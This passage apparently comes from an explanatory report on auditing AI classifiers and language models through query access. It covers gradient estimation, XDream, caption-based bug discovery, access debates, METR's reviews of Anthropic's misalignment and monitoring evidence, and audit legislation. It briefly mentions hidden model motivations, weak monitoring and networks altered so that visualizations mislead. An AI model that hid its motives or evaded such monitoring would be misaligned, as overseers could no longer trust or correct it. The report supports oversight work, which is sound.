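Here eᵢ is an image that is zero everywhere except at value i, and δ is the size of the change. The auditor needs one query for f(x) and one more for each value. A color image 224 pixels on a side has 150,528 values, so a single step takes 150,529 queries. The 512 steps that Prototype Generation uses would take about 77 million.

Using an image generator greatly reduces the number of queries needed. If its latent code has 128 numbers, a step takes 129 queries and 512 steps take 66,048. But as with any generator, the search can only find images that the generator can produce.

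Another approach, natural evolution strategies, changes all the numbers at once in n random directions εᵢ and gives more weight to the directions that raised the score:

g = (1 / nσ) · Σᵢ (f(x + σεᵢ) − f(x)) · εᵢ

where σ sets the size of the changes. If the score is roughly a straight-line function over such small distances and the input has d numbers, the cosine similarity between this estimate and the true gradient is about

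1 / √(1 + (d + 1)/n)

With 100 directions, the cosine similarity between the estimated and true gradients is 0.66 for a code of 128 numbers, so the estimate points broadly the right way. For 150,528 pixel values it is 0.026, which means the estimate is almost unrelated to the true gradient, though a very long search could still make some progress with it.

### Evolving images with XDream

Neuroscientists have the same problem as an auditor with query access, because nobody can compute the gradient of a living neuron. XDream is a program for finding images that excite neurons in a monkey's visual cortex. Xiao and Kreiman (2020), in *XDream*, measured how well it works by running it on artificial networks instead, using only the activation of the unit under study. A run works like this:

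1. Start with 20 random codes for a pretrained image generator.
2. Turn the codes into images, show them to the target network and record one score for each.
3. Give the scores to a genetic algorithm, which proposes 20 new codes, mainly by recombining and slightly changing the best ones.
4. Repeat for 500 generations, or 10,000 images.

The best synthesized image scored 72.42 on CaffeNet's "goldfish" logit, compared with 40.55 for the best of more than 1.4 million ImageNet photographs and 30.67 for the best of 10,000 random ones. The synthesized images' top score stopped rising around generation 300, so about 6,000 queries would have given nearly the same result.

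Xiao and Kreiman repeated this for 100 units in each of four layers of several networks, including one trained on places instead of objects. In every layer except the early layers of two networks, the synthesized images tended to activate a unit more strongly than any photograph in ImageNet. Different random starts changed the final activation by less than 10%, so an auditor with limited resources who wants the highest activation loses little by running only one search.

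A single search is a poor way to find faults, however. Searches from different starting points produced different images, and in the later layers of CaffeNet, an image halfway between two of them activated the unit less than either did. Xiao and Kreiman suggest that the images that strongly activate a unit may form separate groups. An auditor would want an example from each group, because one group might show a goldfish and another only the cue that usually accompanies a goldfish.

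The experiments also used raw activations, which few public interfaces return. With probabilities, a class whose logit leads the others by 40 and one whose logit leads by 70 both round to 1. But an auditor gains little from pushing a score far above anything a photograph produces. Stopping when the class first reaches a high probability saves queries and probably gives a more natural image.

If an interface allows 60 queries a minute, the three searches for one class take the following times:

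| Search | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One pixel value at a time, 512 steps | 77 million | 2.4 years |
| One number at a time in a 128-number code, 512 steps | 66,048 | 18 hours |
| XDream | 10,000 | 2.8 hours |

Even XDream would need about 116 days to search all 1,000 ImageNet classes at this rate. An auditor with a query limit therefore has to prioritize the classes that matter most, such as those where a wrong answer could hurt someone.

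### Finding errors with labels alone

A search for high scores can end with an image that the model labels correctly. Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, looked for errors directly and treated the classifier as a black box. To test how well a ResNet-50 recognizes flies, they

1. asked Imagen, a text-to-image model, for realistic photographs of a fly
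2. ran the pictures through the classifier and kept the errors, ignoring confusions between closely related classes
3. had Flamingo, a captioning model, describe the misclassified pictures
4. generated new pictures from a caption and measured whether the classifier made more errors on them
5. shortened the caption by testing each sentence alone and then dropping adjectives.

A caption that mentioned a blurred background, a yellow flower and the color green came down to "it is on a flower". The researchers ran the procedure on three classes, and for each they chose one wrong label to study:

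| Picture | Wrong label | Rate without the cue | Cue | Rate with the cue | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persian cat | Snow leopard | 0.00022% | Green background | 0.0032% | 14 times |
| Fly | Bee | 0.0014% | On a flower | 0.72% | 497 times |
| Crayfish | Chainlink fence | 0.00047% | In a net | 1.73% | 3,721 times |

Errors are still rare despite these large increases. The classifier answered "bee" for fewer than 1% of the flies on flowers. The rates are also imprecise, because Wiles and colleagues generated pictures only until they had 20 errors in each group. The 95% interval for an increase of 497 times runs from roughly 270 to 920, and the one for 14 times runs from about 8 to 26. All three effects are clearly real for these generated pictures.

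An image generator prompted for a fly on a flower might sometimes produce a bee, because it associates bees with flowers. A classifier that labeled the image "bee" would be correct, but its answer would be counted as an error. This is a serious concern because the error rate is only 0.72%. However, Wiles and colleagues found similar failures with other image generators and on real photographs from Google Image Search, so the generator is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

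An auditor can use the method without gradients, probabilities or a dataset, but measuring rare errors can take millions of queries. The model labels 0.0014% of fly pictures "bee", so collecting 20 of these errors takes about 1.4 million pictures. Collecting 20 Persian cats labeled "snow leopard" takes about 9 million. Once the auditor knows the cue that triggers the fly errors, collecting 20 of them takes only about 2,800 pictures.

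An auditor can avoid most of these queries by not choosing in advance which wrong label to look for. The classifier made qualifying errors on 0.48% of the ordinary fly pictures, so 10,000 pictures would produce about 48 errors to caption. A language model could also propose likely settings, such as flowers, windows and food, and the auditor could test each with a few thousand pictures. This takes fewer queries but finds only settings that the language model proposes.

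### Usage terms and the deployed model

A public interface's terms of use may prohibit reverse engineering or large numbers of automated queries, and either rule could cover an evolutionary search. A provider may also suspend an account that sends thousands of strange images. An auditor can avoid these problems by agreeing with the provider in advance on a number of queries and on permission to search for failures. But the provider then knows which account belongs to the auditor and could treat its queries differently.

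An audit of one model shows little about another, so the auditor also needs to know which model answers ordinary users. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* counts faithfulness as an advantage of query access, because the auditor sees how the system behaves in practice. This holds if the auditor's queries are processed the same way as everyone else's. A copy of the weights doesn't give the same assurance, because the deployed product may crop images differently, filter some answers or run a later version of the model.

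A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if the file does. An auditor can use one to confirm that a developer still has the weights from the audit, but not that the public service runs them. To check the service, the auditor can send saved test images through ordinary accounts and compare the probabilities with those recorded during the audit. They should agree except for small rounding differences. If the service sent 1% of its traffic to a different model at random, 300 such queries would have a 95% chance of reaching that model at least once.

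Someone with white-box access should make this kind of comparison too. Geirhos and colleagues showed that a developer can alter a network so that its visualizations mislead while it processes photographs much as before. If the auditor can reproduce a failure through the public interface, the finding doesn't depend on trusting the visualization.

### The argument over deeper access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* argues that queries alone permit much less scrutiny than other forms of access. An auditor with gradients can search for failures more efficiently, and one with activations can study why they happen. Fine-tuning a copy can bring out abilities that the model doesn't normally show. Documents about how the developer trained and tested the model can help the auditor aim these tests at likely problems. The paper also recommends that auditors state what access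 they had, because readers need to know this to interpret a result.

The calculations above support the point about efficiency. A gradient search over pixels takes 512 forward and 512 backward passes through the network, while the simplest replacement that uses only queries takes 77 million of them. Planted triggers are an even stronger example, since an auditor with only query access could try possible triggers for years without any sign of progress.

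*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that query access is the minimum an informative audit needs, and that it reduces some of the risks of stronger access. The same test works on any model, whatever its design. The two papers are compatible because this one leaves open when auditors need more access. It also describes sending repeated queries to an AI system as straightforward, which is true of a few thousand queries but hardly of 77 million.

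The language model experiments described earlier give each side some support. The tools that worked best on the models Sheshadri and colleagues built needed only queries, but the agent that looked for a model's hidden motivation did much better when it could read translated activations.

Developers object that deeper access could leak the model, and for some kinds of access this is easy to show. Suppose a developer lets an auditor see the 2,048 activations in the next-to-last layer of a ResNet-50 and all 1,000 logits. Each logit is a weighted sum of those activations plus a constant. The activations and logits from 2,049 sufficiently different images give the auditor enough equations to solve for every weight and constant. The auditor could then copy the whole final layer, which contains about 2 million of the network's 25.6 million parameters.

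An auditor's own computers are another weak point. *Update on Security at METR* (2026) describes two incidents at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. In March 2026, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. If auditors stored copies of unreleased models, a similar attack could be much more serious.

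The usual approach is to let auditors examine the model while the developer keeps control of it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* discusses technical, physical and legal safeguards, including special interfaces, secure rooms on the developer's premises and confidentiality agreements. For example, a developer could offer an interface that returns the gradient for an image without releasing the weights. Feature visualization would then need 512 requests per image. The gradients would still reveal some information about the network, so the developer would want to limit the number of requests.

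None of these safeguards protects the people in the training data, since an auditor could still use model inversion on the developer's premises.

### What METR could see at Anthropic

METR's work with Anthropic in late 2026 shows how much the terms of access affect an auditor's judgment. Its reviews cover dangerous behavior in advanced language models and don't test synthesized inputs, but an auditor of an image classifier would face the same limits.

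Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that catastrophic harm from misaligned models was unlikely. It covers the company's models as of July 15, 2026, including an internal one that the public could not query. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, but it redacted nothing, and METR says its conclusions did not change during Anthropic's prepublication check.

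Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

The reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because they had seen examples that the company left out of the public report. But Anthropic had also chosen what went into the internal report, so the reviewers still depended on the company's selection of evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight.

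METR had far more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published two weeks later, which drew on a private version of the report and extensive other unpublished data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

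According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the public can't see most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to keep out details that could help rival developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, state that redactions existed, and list which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Outsiders therefore know that the evidence exists but can't check how METR interpreted it. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were quite uncertain about it.

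An auditor might also synthesize an image showing that a supplier's classifier responds to a watermark, but the contract could let the supplier redact it. The right to disclose the redaction is then worth having, because a report with a known gap misleads people less than one that looks complete.

On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff almost the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, along with company hardware and a place to work (reported by Akinai, 2026). Anthropic can't veto the publication of their risk analysis. Jurkovic and colleagues began their review before this announcement and did not have such access. A leading developer therefore considers on-site access workable, but the arrangement is voluntary, and Anthropic could presumably end it.

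Other companies have also given external auditors some access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot assessment behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risk from AI agents that the companies use internally.

### What rules and proposals would give auditors

In Europe, the main document is the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, which developers can choose to sign. Signatories agree to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with fewer safeguards, with exceptions for cases such as models similar to ones already shown to be safe enough. The developer can provide this access through an interface or on its own premises. This choice matters a lot for synthesizing inputs, because an ordinary interface limits evaluators to the query methods above.

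*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on rules requiring developers of advanced models to adopt and publish safety frameworks. These frameworks describe what a company intends to do, so an auditor still needs access to the model to find out whether those plans worked.

Critics of voluntary arrangements want more than that. In September 2026, a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to US Senate leaders that audits of AI models "must be both mandatory and conducted independently", in a letter published by ARI (2026), the group Americans for Responsible Innovation. As of early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, none of which is law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

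| Proposal | Who would test the models | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set safety standards and block a release |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Refuse approval, which every advanced model would need before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organizations | Block dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards |

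The SAFE AI Act would give outsiders the closest view. Its evaluators would test models both before a company used them internally and before it released them, so the tests would cover models the public can't access. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) also mentions civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a dangerous model. But most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months.

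A government tester working inside a company could still have only a chat window, with no access to gradients, activations or training data. For the methods in this field, the level of access that a final law specifies would matter more than where the tester works.

Proposals also differ on who should do the testing. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases on an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act, Andrew Freedman of Fathom called for "a competitive market of independent verifiers". Competition could produce better tools, but if developers choose and pay the verifiers, it could also reward lenient ones. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that there are only about five leading developers, so government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry from nothing. It also warns that a testing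 requirement has force only if the agency has enough staff and tools to keep up with new models.

The White House is acting sooner than Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given leading developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors. These auditors will depend on the access their contracts provide.

These US proposals cover the most advanced models, so they would do little for someone auditing a hospital's pneumonia detector or a factory's inspection camera, although most of the image methods were built for classifiers of that kind. The buyer of such a system can often get better access than a regulator's minimum by asking for it before signing the contract. The most useful things to request are the preprocessing numbers, unrounded probabilities for every class, access to gradients on the supplier's premises if the weights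 are secret, and notice of every change to the model. If the supplier started from a public network, the network's name would also help, because the auditor could then use that network as a reference model.
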